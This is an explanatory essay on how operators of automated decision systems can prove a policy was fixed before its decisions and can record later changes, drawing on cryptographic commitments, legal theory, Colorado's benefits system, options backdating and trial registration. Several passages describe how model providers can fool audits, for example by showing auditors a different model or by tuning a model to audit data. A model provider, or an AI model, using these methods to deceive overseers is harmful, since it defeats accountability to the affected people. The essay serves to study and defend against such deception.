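# Proving that an automated decision policy came before its decisions, and keeping records of policy changes

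## What has to be proved, and the tools for proving it

Government agencies and companies use software to decide, or help decide, which tax returns to audit, which benefit claims to investigate, who gets a loan and which travellers to search. A decision policy is everything that determines the outcome of such a decision once the facts of the case are known. It includes the program code, any statistical model the code relies on, the thresholds, the written instructions and the settings. The operator is whoever runs the policy, the subjects are the people the decisions are about, and an overseer is a court, regulator or auditor responsible for checking the policy. Subjects and overseers often cannot see the policy, and even when they can, they usually cannot tell when the operator settled on it.

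This leaves an operator free to write a rule with a particular person in mind. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article, describes a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, guesses what their returns will contain and tailors its selection rule to match. The rule can single out an individual without naming them, for example by giving extra weight to one postal code, one gender and one birth month. An operator can also change the rule after the decision. When a subject complains, the operator can swap a discriminatory rule for a neutral one and give the court the neutral one as though it had been in force all along. Statistical models make both kinds of manipulation easier, because an operator can often find or make a model that is about as accurate as the original but reverses the outcome for a chosen person (Chou, Huynh and colleagues,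 2026, *Adversarial Multiplicity*).

Policy changes that aren't aimed at any one person raise the same difficulty. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool when it decides whom to detain. The tool could once recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but after a change in 2017 it never recommended release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, the change cut actual releases from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. An ICE spokesperson confirmed the change to Reuters in 2018, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) say they were the first to obtain the tool's algorithm and publish its method. Someone whom ICE detained in the months after the change would have struggled to learn that the rule was new,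 let alone prove it.

Suppose a benefits agency scores 40,000 claims a year and investigates every claim that scores 0.70 or more. Later it lowers the threshold to 0.65. A claim that scores 0.67 would be investigated under the new threshold but not the old one. If the claimant asks why they were investigated, the answer depends on which threshold was in force at the time, and the agency keeps all the records.

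### Procedural regularity

The condition that such an agency should be able to demonstrate is what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity: the operator makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. "Announced" is weaker than it sounds. They allow for rules whose content stays secret, so long as outsiders can verify that a rule existed and that the operator followed it. They argue that an operator who designs a system for the purpose can give four guarantees:

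1. The operator used the same policy for every decision.
2. The operator fully specified the policy, and reliably recorded that choice, before it knew who the particular subjects would be.
3. Anyone who has the specified policy and the inputs to a decision can reproduce that decision.
4. If a decision needs random inputs, no interested party controls them.

The agency must fix its policy before it sees the claims, which is stricter than fixing it before the decisions. Suppose the invented agency received a batch of claims on Monday, read them, chose its threshold on Tuesday and ran the scoring on Wednesday. The threshold would predate every decision, but the agency would still fail the requirement because it knew on Tuesday which claimants each possible threshold would catch.

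A program may give a different answer on the next run if it reads the clock or depends on whichever version of a shared software library is installed. To make its decisions reproducible, the operator has to treat such dependencies as inputs and record them. The guarantee about random inputs matters for random audits and for lotteries such as the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which the article redesigns as its worked example.

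### The date, the use and the merit of a policy

An operator defending a decision tends to assert together that the policy existed by a certain date, that it produced the decision, and that it is a good policy. Each assertion needs separate evidence. The invented agency might prove that its 0.70 threshold existed in January but have applied a different threshold in March. Even if it also proves that it used the 0.70 threshold, the score might be a poor guide to which claims deserve investigation.

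Cryptographic records can support the claims about date and use, but they cannot show that a policy is wise or just. Kroll and colleagues say explicitly that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bad model can pass a cryptographic audit. It examines schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that its model is accurate without revealing the model, and must then use that same model on its customers. The cryptography ensures that customers get the audited model. But the company could see the audit data before it settled on a model, and by engineering its training data it could produce one that scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh cases of the same kind. Luck and colleagues propose testing on data independent of both the model and its training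 data, which in practice means that the company must finalise the model before it sees the test data.

Evidence of when a policy was set and whether it was used still matters, because without it no one can be sure which policy to judge on its merits. Joshua Kroll, first author of *Accountable Algorithms*, wrote in a 2016 post for the London School of Economics that unless one knows whether a system actually made a decision, it is very difficult to ask whether the system is fair or lawful. For example, an auditor's finding that a policy treats two groups of claimants alike doesn't show how the agency treated them if it used a different policy.

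### Why publishing the source code is not enough

Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and Kroll and colleagues grant that it often helps, but an operator sometimes has good reason to keep a policy secret. If a tax authority publishes the signs it treats as evidence of fraud, cheats will stop showing them. A lender may have a legitimate interest in protecting its underwriting formula, and the inputs to a decision may include legally protected medical or financial data. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) explains that transparency rules require regulators to disclose their own algorithmic tools, which risks making those tools easy to evade.

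Some appeals to secrecy are less persuasive. France's national family-benefits fund, the Cnaf, is a real counterpart to the invented agency. It uses a risk score to help inspectors choose which files to check (Cnaf, 2026). The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two models that the fund used between 2010 and 2018, but the fund refused to hand over the version then in use. In a later court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) said that the fund put a new version of its algorithm online on 15 January 2026 and five days later was still defending the secrecy of its current source code, without mentioning the publication. This is one litigant's account of the other, but Cnaf confirms that a new model came into use that January and that the code is on its website. The new code is of little help to a claimant whom an older model flagged.

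Reading code is also a poor way to find out what a program will do. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could inspect. The error passed an open review and went unnoticed for two years, and commercial tools built to find such errors missed it. Machine learning adds a further obstacle, because the code may show only how the system learns, not the rule it learns from the data to sort one claimant from another.

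Running the program helps, but a tester can try only a small share of the possible inputs. There is also no general procedure that can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, as Rice's theorem showed in 1953. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so an operator can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a program that others can check. This is why Kroll and colleagues want operators to build in accountability from the start.

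Publishing the code is even weaker evidence when the program draws random numbers. Any outcome that some draw could have produced is consistent with the published code, and operators can rerun the program until they get the result they want.

Policies also change. Search engines and spam filters need constant adjustment as people adapt to them, and some learning systems update themselves after every decision, so a rule is out of date by the time it is disclosed. Even planned changes can be hard to follow. Minutes of the French fund's ethics committee, Cnaf (2025), describe a plan to run two models side by side from January 2026 to March 2027 and combine them into each month's risk score, using weights that change over time. To check a score from the middle of that period, an outsider would need both models and that month's weights.

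Finally, even if the code is public, short, uses no randomness and never changes, nothing yet connects it to any decision. Kroll observes that an operator can release all the code it supposedly used without giving any assurance that it did not decide arbitrarily. Ordinary activity logs do not solve this problem, because whoever controls the computer can rewrite them like any other file.

### Why black-box tests are not enough

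An overseer can test the system without examining its code, by submitting cases and recording the answers. This is called a black-box test. It can reveal real problems, but it measures only the answers the overseer receives, and subjects may receive different ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses this situation, in which a platform exposes one model to its users and another to the auditor.

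A provider may need to change very few answers to cheat an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum for a test that compares how often two groups get a favourable answer. With 400 test cases, split evenly between the groups, a provider has to change two answers to hide one percentage point of disparity. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

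Even an honest operator can spoil a test by updating the system while the test is running. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. A test run today is also weak evidence about a decision made last March. Chou and colleagues ask whether an entirely new model may be used to judge a dispute over the output of a constantly updated one. They recommend that firms keep dated versions, so that the model in use at the time can be used to settle the dispute. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found none that requires an operator to commit to a specific procedure before deployment. A language model did the initial search and people reviewed the results, so the list may have gaps.

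### The basic tools

The operator could have prepared published code and test results after the decisions were made. The tools below produce evidence that is much harder to make up later.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that in practice no other file will match. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a design for recording automated policy decisions, labels each policy version with the hash of its exact source text. The program that makes the decisions works from that same text, so nobody can attach the label to unrelated logic.

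A commitment is a short published value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope holding a document that outsiders cannot read and the operator cannot replace. To open the commitment, the operator reveals the file and a key, which anyone can then check against the published value.

A sealed envelope in the operator's own drawer doesn't prove when its contents were written. The operator needs a timestamp, which is evidence outside its control that a piece of data existed by a certain time. Publication in a newspaper would provide one. A transparency log is a public list that operators can add to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. Each entry can include a cryptographic commitment to earlier ones. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) explains that altering a past record then invalidates the entries after it.

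With these tools, the invented agency could show that its 0.70 threshold existed when it says it did. To show that it applied the threshold to a particular claim, it needs another tool, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. If the agency has committed to its policy, the claimant's details and the outcome, it can prove that applying the policy to those details gives that outcome, while keeping all three private. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* combines such proofs with commitments in a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating and lets the public audit compliance with secret rules.

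The other option is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running. An overseer can compare the hash in that statement with the hash of the policy on record. Godinot and colleagues point out that the overseer then has to trust another party, the company that made the hardware.

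## Why rules should be fixed before cases and changes recorded

Fixing a policy in advance and recording every change takes an operator time and limits its freedom to act. The reasons for doing so anyway are older than automated decisions. They come from legal philosophy, the law of due process, and evidence about executives who could choose a date, and medical researchers who could choose a measure of success, after seeing the results.

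### Fuller's requirements

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler can issue any number of commands and still fail to make law. He illustrated this with an imaginary king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. Rex writes a code but keeps it secret. He then announces that each January he will settle the previous year's disputes with hindsight. When he finally publishes a usable code, he amends it so often that his subjects can't keep up. When the amendments stop, they discover that his judgments have little to do with the code. Fuller drew eight requirements from Rex's failures: rules should be general, public, forward-looking, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should follow them.

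An argument about reciprocity underlies the list. Fuller described law as the enterprise of governing people's conduct by rules, which people can take part in only if they can find out what the rules are and rely on them. In effect, the government assures its citizens that if they follow the announced rules, it will judge them by those rules. Fuller thought that a government that failed completely on any one requirement would have no legal system at all, rather than a bad one. Short of complete failure, he treated most of the requirements as matters of degree.

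Four of Fuller's eight requirements for law matter most for automated decisions. Rules should be public, even if not everyone reads them. Fuller pointed out that most people copy others who know the law better, that publication lets citizens criticise a rule, and that without it nobody can check whether officials are ignoring the rule. Rules should apply only to later conduct, because a rule made today can't guide what someone did yesterday. They also shouldn't change often, because a person who planned around last month's rule is hardly better off than one judged by a rule made afterwards. Finally, official action has to match the announced rules, or the other requirements are worth little. Fuller thought this requirement the most complex of the eight, because officials can depart from a rule through bribery, prejudice or simple misreading.

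The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that these are principles for making rules effective, and that a government can satisfy them while pursuing wicked ends. This is a fair limit on the argument, and it also applies to procedural regularity.

Fuller was mainly concerned with rules that guide citizens' behavior, such as a limit on how much a person may earn and still receive a benefit. The invented agency instead uses its 0.70 threshold to decide whom to investigate, and an honest claimant has no need to plan around it. Fuller's point about guiding conduct therefore applies only weakly to such a threshold, but his point about checking officials applies fully.

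### General rules and individual hearings

Under the US Constitution, people's procedural protections depend on whether the government is making a general rule or deciding an individual case. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that property owners were entitled to a hearing because the city had based a special tax on facts about each owner's situation. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, it found no such right when a tax increase applied to all property owners alike. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, it is impractical to give each of them a direct say in its adoption. Congress later partly filled this gap by requiring US agencies, when they make binding general rules, to normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them in the final version.

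This division of labour assumes that general rules really are general. An agency that drafts a rule after reading the case files can aim it at particular people, yet owe them only the protections that go with a general rule. Doing so is much harder if the agency has to settle the rule before the files arrive.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued that programmers who translate a policy into code change it, usually without meaning to. Her example is a federal rule that limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The code would then subject all of these adults to a harsher policy that no agency had proposed and the public had had no chance to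 comment on.

Citron argues that a programming mistake can still amount to a rule, because courts look at what an agency does, whatever it intended. She cites a federal appeals court that found an agency had in effect adopted a binding rule, because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A program that applies the same distortion hundreds of thousands of times is at least as consistent. A more serious difficulty for her argument is that US law exempts "interpretative" rules, which only clarify existing ones, from public comment. Every translation into code involves some interpretation, and Citron accepts that agencies could not write a formal rule for each interpretation. Her argument is therefore strongest where the code contradicts the official policy or adds to it.

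### Colorado's benefits system

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide claims for Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and welfare. A contractor built the software that ran the rules, and state programmers wrote the rules into "decision tables". The state piloted the system for only twenty days in a few counties before using it statewide.

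By Citron's count, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between its launch and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another denied it to pregnant women, contrary to federal law. A third cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, which Colorado law did not allow. Some rules wrongly granted benefits, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week.

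The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in this period, and one newspaper report put the errors at up to 11,000 a month. The error rate for food stamps was about 2.93 percent before the launch and 7.42 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 percent. Not all of that increase came from bad rules, because caseworkers also entered wrong facts, and there was no reliable way to tell the two causes apart in the system. But a separate review by the consultancy Deloitte counted 175 distinct defects in the Medicaid rules alone in 2005, so Citron's count was not the only evidence of problems with the rules.

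Citron could count the incorrect rules only because the programmers kept release notes, dated lists of the corrections they made to the decision tables. These notes gave Colorado a change record of a sort, but nothing linked them to individual cases, because the system kept no audit trail (a log of the facts and rules behind each decision). An outsider could learn that programmers had corrected a rule on pregnant women in February 2005, but a woman who had lost her Medicaid the previous November could not readily find out whether that rule was the reason.

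The state's remedies made later reconstruction even harder. While waiting for corrections, caseworkers entered fictitious data so that a faulty rule would produce the right answer, and officials issued 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. Running a corrected rule on the stored data later could therefore produce a wrong answer.

Similar problems arose outside Colorado. An inspector general's review of the equivalent system in Texas found no way to determine what information the system had used to calculate benefits. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron later co-wrote, describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' visits to disabled residents with a software company's algorithm. The algorithm cut an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems", and the programme's administrators ended up in federal court.

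### What an overseer cannot find out without change records

The most basic gap is that an overseer can't tell which version of the policy produced a decision. Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or the programmers may have wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. If the facts were wrong, due process gives her a hearing to correct them. If the rule was new, the agency should have let the public comment on it before using it. Without a record of which rule the system applied, she doesn't know which complaint to make.

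The same gap stops an agency from repairing its own mistakes, because once programmers find a bad rule, somebody has to find the people it harmed. Colorado's system could not list the people it had found ineligible or whose benefits it had ended.

For an overseer who looks at totals, the problem is telling a change in the rule from a change in the cases. Suppose the invented benefits agency investigates a third more claims this year than last. It may have lowered its threshold from 0.70 to 0.65, or it may have kept the threshold while more claims came in with high scores. The totals fit both explanations. With a dated record of the threshold and last year's scores, the overseer can count how many of last year's claims the agency would have investigated at 0.65. If that count is a third higher than the number it actually investigated, the new threshold is enough to explain the rise. The comparison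 works only if the agency didn't change its scoring model, so the overseer needs a record of changes to the model too. Similarly, the fall in releases after ICE altered its risk tool in 2017 could have been mistaken for a change in the kind of people it was arresting.

Records should also show who authorised a change. Colorado's system prompted caseworkers to state whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy called for the question. Citron filed an open-records request for the decision tables and the accompanying notes, but received only the corrections. She could not tell whether the question came from a programmer or a policy official. This matters because an official may have had the authority to interpret the policy, while a programmer almost certainly did not.

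### Backdated stock options

These arguments assume that people will take advantage of an unverified date if they can. American companies that paid executives in stock options provide good evidence that some do.

A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Companies have usually set that price at the market price on the day they grant the option, partly because accounting rules once let them record no expense if they did. If a share costs $100 today and cost $80 three weeks ago, a company that pretends it made the grant three weeks ago gives the executive an immediate gain of $20 a share. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, accused the software company Peregrine Systems of doing this systematically. According to the complaint, an administrator looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings,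 found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date.

Until August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a stock option grant. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act cut the deadline to two business days after the grant, starting on 29 August 2002. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used the change as a natural experiment. If companies were choosing grant dates with hindsight, share prices should tend to fall before the official date and rise after it, and this pattern should fade once companies had only two business days to look back.

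Heron and Lie measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that a standard model of market-wide factors does not predict. For 1,647 grants to chief executives between January 2000 and the rule change, the average abnormal return was −5.61 percent over the thirty trading days up to the grant and +3.67 percent over the thirty days after it. For 1,578 grants after the change, at firms in the same database, the figures were −1.03 percent and +0.99 percent. Heron and Lie left out grants made within a day of the anniversary of an earlier one, since a company can't backdate a grant it scheduled in advance. They examined those scheduled grants separately and found little or no pattern.

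They then sorted all 3,735 unscheduled grants from after the change, including those at smaller firms, by how long the executive took to report.

| Time from grant to filing | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| Two trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| Three trading days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
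| More than three trading days | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

Neither figure in the top row differs significantly from zero. The longer an executive took, the luckier the grant date looked. About 21 percent of the grants broke the two-day rule.

Around 2002, Enron and WorldCom had just collapsed, and investors were watching executives more closely. Heron and Lie accept that this may have contributed, but it can't easily explain why quick and slow reporters differed after the change. The data on the earlier grants also came from company proxy statements, whereas the data on the later ones came from SEC filings. And executives largely chose how quickly to report, so the table doesn't prove that faster filing would have made the slow reporters honest. The comparison across the rule change is better evidence on that point, because the new deadline applied to everyone.

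The lesson that applies best here is that insiders can backdate a record only within the gap between the date they claim for it and the date an outsider receives it. A two-day gap was short enough to remove most of the pattern for stock options. It would be far too long for a program that can decide thousands of cases in an afternoon, so the program's decision policy has to be on record before the first case arrives.

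Some of this evidence doesn't apply to decision rules. The study didn't measure how often agencies or companies backdate their rules, and few officials stand to gain as directly as an executive with options. Backdated rules would also be harder to detect. Researchers caught the options backdating because share prices are public, so they could see that the dates were improbably favorable. No comparable public data would show that a threshold an agency dated to January was actually set in March.

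### Registered clinical trials

Medical researchers have faced a similar temptation. A trial of a heart drug may measure heart attacks, strokes, deaths, blood pressure and much else. If the researchers choose the main measure after seeing the data, they can usually find one that makes the drug look like a success. To prevent this, researchers enter their main measure, called the primary outcome, in a public registry, ideally before they enrol any patients.

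In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared trials published before and after the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. They looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8 percent) did. About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and before registration some of their researchers might have presented that measure as the main result.

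The difference is striking, but the study covered only 55 trials, and the two groups come from different periods. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials more often compared a new treatment with an existing one, which would make success harder, and found no change. Industry sponsorship did not explain the difference either. But routine care for heart disease improved over those decades, which leaves a new drug less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out either explanation. The year 2000 also does not cleanly separate registered trials from unregistered ones. Registration became compulsory in stages. Leading medical journals insisted on it from 2005, and Congress widened the legal duty in 2007. A trial published soon after 2000 must have started before the registry existed, so it can't have been registered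 in advance.

The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had declared in advance. Over six weeks, his team took all 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals and compared the published outcomes with each trial's original protocol or, failing that, its registry entry. The team published its findings in 2019. On average, researchers correctly reported 76 percent of a trial's planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of its secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without disclosing the additions. The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction and wrote to the journals, which published 23 of the letters.

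Some of the switches may have had good reasons, and editors at one of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, disputed some of the team's assessments. But all five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change. Editors, reviewers and readers could see the registry entries throughout, yet the journals still published papers with discrepancies.

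For automated decisions, the trial evidence supports fixing the criterion before seeing the data and assigning someone to compare the record with what happened afterwards. It is less helpful on managing change, because a trial is designed to answer one question and then ends, while a benefits policy may run for years and have to change many times for good reasons.

### Rules that people can game

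The most common objection to announcing rules in advance is that people will exploit them. Kroll and colleagues raise this objection for both airport security screening and tax audits. Citron wants agencies to publish their source code, but she makes a possible exception for the list that bars suspected terrorists from flying.

Committing to a secret rule preserves only one of the benefits that Fuller saw in publication, the check on officials, and only if somebody eventually verifies the rule or how the operator used it. It gives no guidance to people who want to comply, and nobody can criticise a rule they haven't seen. That is a reasonable trade for an investigation threshold, but it would be a poor one for Medicaid eligibility rules, because people should know what they are entitled to.

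Operators can also overstate the danger of disclosing a rule. If a rule measures what the operator cares about, people who adapt to it are doing what the operator wants. The risk is greatest when a rule relies on a signal, such as a phrase on a form, that cheats can easily alter without changing anything else. Even when a rule has to be secret while in use, an agency can often publish it afterwards, unless the new rule is so similar that the old one would reveal it.

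### Ambiguity that lawmakers intend

Legislators often leave a law vague on purpose. They may be unable to agree on anything more precise, want an expert agency to settle the details, or expect cases they can't foresee. Requiring a complete rule in advance seems to remove this flexibility.

Automating a vague rule removes much of its ambiguity. A program has to do something definite with every case, so whoever writes the code or trains the model has to resolve the ambiguity. Fixing and recording the policy only makes that choice visible. Kroll and colleagues expect such methods to force people to examine decision rules more carefully and to prompt debate about the underlying policy. Legislators who chose vague words to avoid that debate may not welcome it, but without it, the choice is left to an unelected programmer.

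A stronger version of the objection is that some decisions shouldn't follow a complete rule. Citron agrees, arguing that agencies should not automate a policy that calls for human discretion, such as one that lets people plead extenuating circumstances. She also worries that automation will tempt agencies to choose overly simple policies. According to a legal-services worker she cites, technical staff in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A duty to specify everything beforehand could add to that pressure. When a decision calls for discretion, the operator can commit to the automated part and have officials record their reasons for the rest.

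### Correcting mistakes without losing the record

The most important objection is that a fixed rule locks in its errors. If the invented agency discovers in March that its threshold flags the wrong people, keeping that threshold until December just for consistency would be perverse.

An operator that fixes its rules beforehand can still replace a policy whenever it likes, provided it records the new version before applying it to new cases. Colorado's experience also suggests that freedom to change the rules doesn't guarantee quick corrections. No commitment prevented the state from changing its rules, yet the *Denver Post* was reporting trouble with the rule on cancer patients in May 2005, and programmers didn't correct it until March 2007.

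However, a demanding process for every change to a program would lead people to avoid it and make changes where no one records them. Citron notes a familiar complaint that American rulemaking has become so slow and costly that agencies avoid it and make policy in other ways. She proposes that programmers simply fix code that departs from settled policy, while changes that amount to new policy go through public comment. Both kinds of change can be recorded, since a dated entry takes minutes, whereas public comment can take months. In an emergency, the operator can record the change at once and leave the fuller review until later.

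Past decisions need separate treatment. Fuller disliked retroactive rules but thought that a government sometimes needs them to repair its own failures. He imagined a law that made marriages valid only if the certificate carried a special stamp, and a breakdown at the state printing works that left no stamps available. A later law declaring those marriages valid would protect people who had done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, Colorado should have reopened the claims that its faulty rules had rejected. Using a retroactive rule to take something away from people is much harder to justify. Colorado's system also sent 11,000 notices telling people that it had overpaid them, without explaining what they should do.

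Rules that nobody revisits are also a problem, and legislatures commonly deal with them through review dates and sunset clauses. A review date requires someone to look at a rule again by a certain day. A sunset clause ends the rule on that day unless someone renews it. The invented agency could adopt its 0.65 threshold for twelve months, after which the threshold would return to 0.70 unless the agency published the results and renewed the lower one. Anyone who wanted to keep the lower threshold would then have to make the case for it.

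Sunset clauses work less well if renewal becomes a habit. Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Expiry can also do damage, because claims keep arriving after a rule lapses and the agency needs some rule for deciding them. A sunset clause for an automated policy should therefore name the version that takes over, and the operator should record the switch like any other change. A review date is usually enough for a minor setting. A sunset clause makes more sense for a policy that the operator adopted in a hurry or on weak evidence, where the greater risk is that a temporary measure stays in force because nobody reconsiders it.

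## Deciding what counts as the policy

A commitment protects only the files that the operator includes in it. Suppose the invented benefits agency publishes a commitment to its scoring program in January. Each time it runs, the program reads the investigation threshold, 0.70, from a settings file that the commitment doesn't cover. In March, an official changes the threshold in that file to 0.65. The agency now investigates more claims, but the program still matches the January commitment, and the agency can truthfully say that it hasn't changed the code.

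This loophole can arise without bad faith, because programmers routinely keep settings outside the code so that they can adjust a system without rebuilding it. Before committing to a policy, an operator therefore has to assemble a bundle of all the files and written rules that determine the system's decisions, and a manifest that lists every item in the bundle with its hash.

### A test for missing pieces

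An overseer can check whether a bundle is complete by trying to reproduce past decisions using only the bundle and the saved case inputs. The overseer loads both onto a clean computer with no network connection, runs the program and compares the outcomes with the recorded ones. If the agency had left out its settings file, the program would stop with an error or use a default threshold, and the overseer would see that the bundle was incomplete.

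A bundle can pass this test and still be incomplete. The program may open an outside file only in unusual cases, such as claims from one district, and a sample of ordinary claims would miss that. The operator can guard against this by running the program in an environment that blocks access to anything not on the manifest. The program then fails as soon as it tries to open an undeclared file, while someone can still investigate.

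An operator can also disguise part of the policy as a case input. Suppose each claim arrives with a "priority" field that another office calculates by its own rules. The overseer would reproduce every outcome because the field is among the saved inputs, even though the other office had made the real decision. The manifest should define every input, and if a program calculates one of them, the bundle should include that program. Outside facts, such as an employer's payroll record, are genuine inputs, and the operator should save them as they stood when it made the decision.

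### What belongs in the bundle

| Item | How it can change a decision | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and compiled program | The program that runs may not match the published source | Hash both, and include build instructions so that an overseer can compile the source and compare |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | New weights give new scores | Hash the file |
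| Thresholds | A lower threshold catches more people | Put them in a listed file, with rules for ties and rounding |
| Lookup tables | A revised table of average rents can make the same claim look suspicious | Hash each edition |
| System prompts (standing instructions to a language model) | Different wording can produce a different answer | Hash the exact text, including the template that inserts the case details |
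| Retrieved documents | A search chooses what the model reads before it answers | Hash a snapshot of the collection, its index and the search program |
| Filters | They remove cases before scoring or block answers afterwards | Hash the rules and record the order in which they run |
| Sampling settings | They control how much chance enters a language model's answer and how long the answer can be | Record every value, including defaults, and the source of any random numbers |
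| Software libraries | The same code can behave differently with another version | Hash a complete image of the installed software |
| Rules for human override | An official can reverse the program's result | Commit to a written rule on who may do so and on what grounds |

Some of these settings look minor but can greatly change a model's results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one language model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems several times, changing only the maximum length of its answers. The model got 0.08 percent right with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off every answer, and 93.18 percent right with a limit of 1,024. In another test, Verma kept the model's written answers and changed only the rule for finding the final number in them. Accuracy ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. An agency that has a language model write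 an assessment, and then searches the text for a recommendation, relies on a similar rule and should list it.

The inference engine, the program that loads a language model and generates its output, matters too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a standard reference program, keeping the model, prompts and hardware the same. For one model, the best and worst scores on the mathematics problems were 16.6 percentage points apart. They traced such differences to default settings that vary between engines and to shortcuts that speed up the calculation. The effect is often small, and for three of the five models the gap on those problems was under half a point. But an operator can't know how large the effect is for its own model without checking, and recording the engine and its version takes almost no effort.

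Many operators rent a language model from a provider over the internet and have no weights file to hash. The model's name doesn't reliably identify it, because providers may put a new version behind the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a remedy in which the provider commits to its model and proves that each answer came from it. Without such a proof, the manifest can record only which version the provider claims to have supplied. Once the provider withdraws a version, nobody can rerun the decisions made with it. An operator that needs reproducible decisions is better off running a model whose weights it holds.

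Retrieved documents are awkward because the collection may change daily. Saving what the search returned in each case would let an overseer rerun the decision, but it wouldn't show that the operator had fixed the documents beforehand. Someone could have added a memo the day before a particular claim came up.

Nobody can hash an official's judgment. But if officials record their reasons for each override, an overseer can reproduce the program's recommendation and review the overrides separately. If officials reverse a third of the recommendations, the committed program is a poor guide to the agency's decisions.

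### Why the same model can give different answers

Even a complete bundle may not reproduce a decision exactly. Computers usually store fractions to a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1.

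Different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, may add the same numbers in different orders, and so may a single GPU when its workload changes. A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, so one person's answer can depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to a language model set to always choose the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

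A different outcome matters more to a claimant than different wording. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how often outcomes change when the computer does the arithmetic differently. They used public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions, and kept the models and thresholds fixed. A decision can change only if the error in the case's score is at least as large as the distance from the score to the threshold: |*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|, where *s* is the score under exact arithmetic, *t* is the threshold and *δ* is the error.

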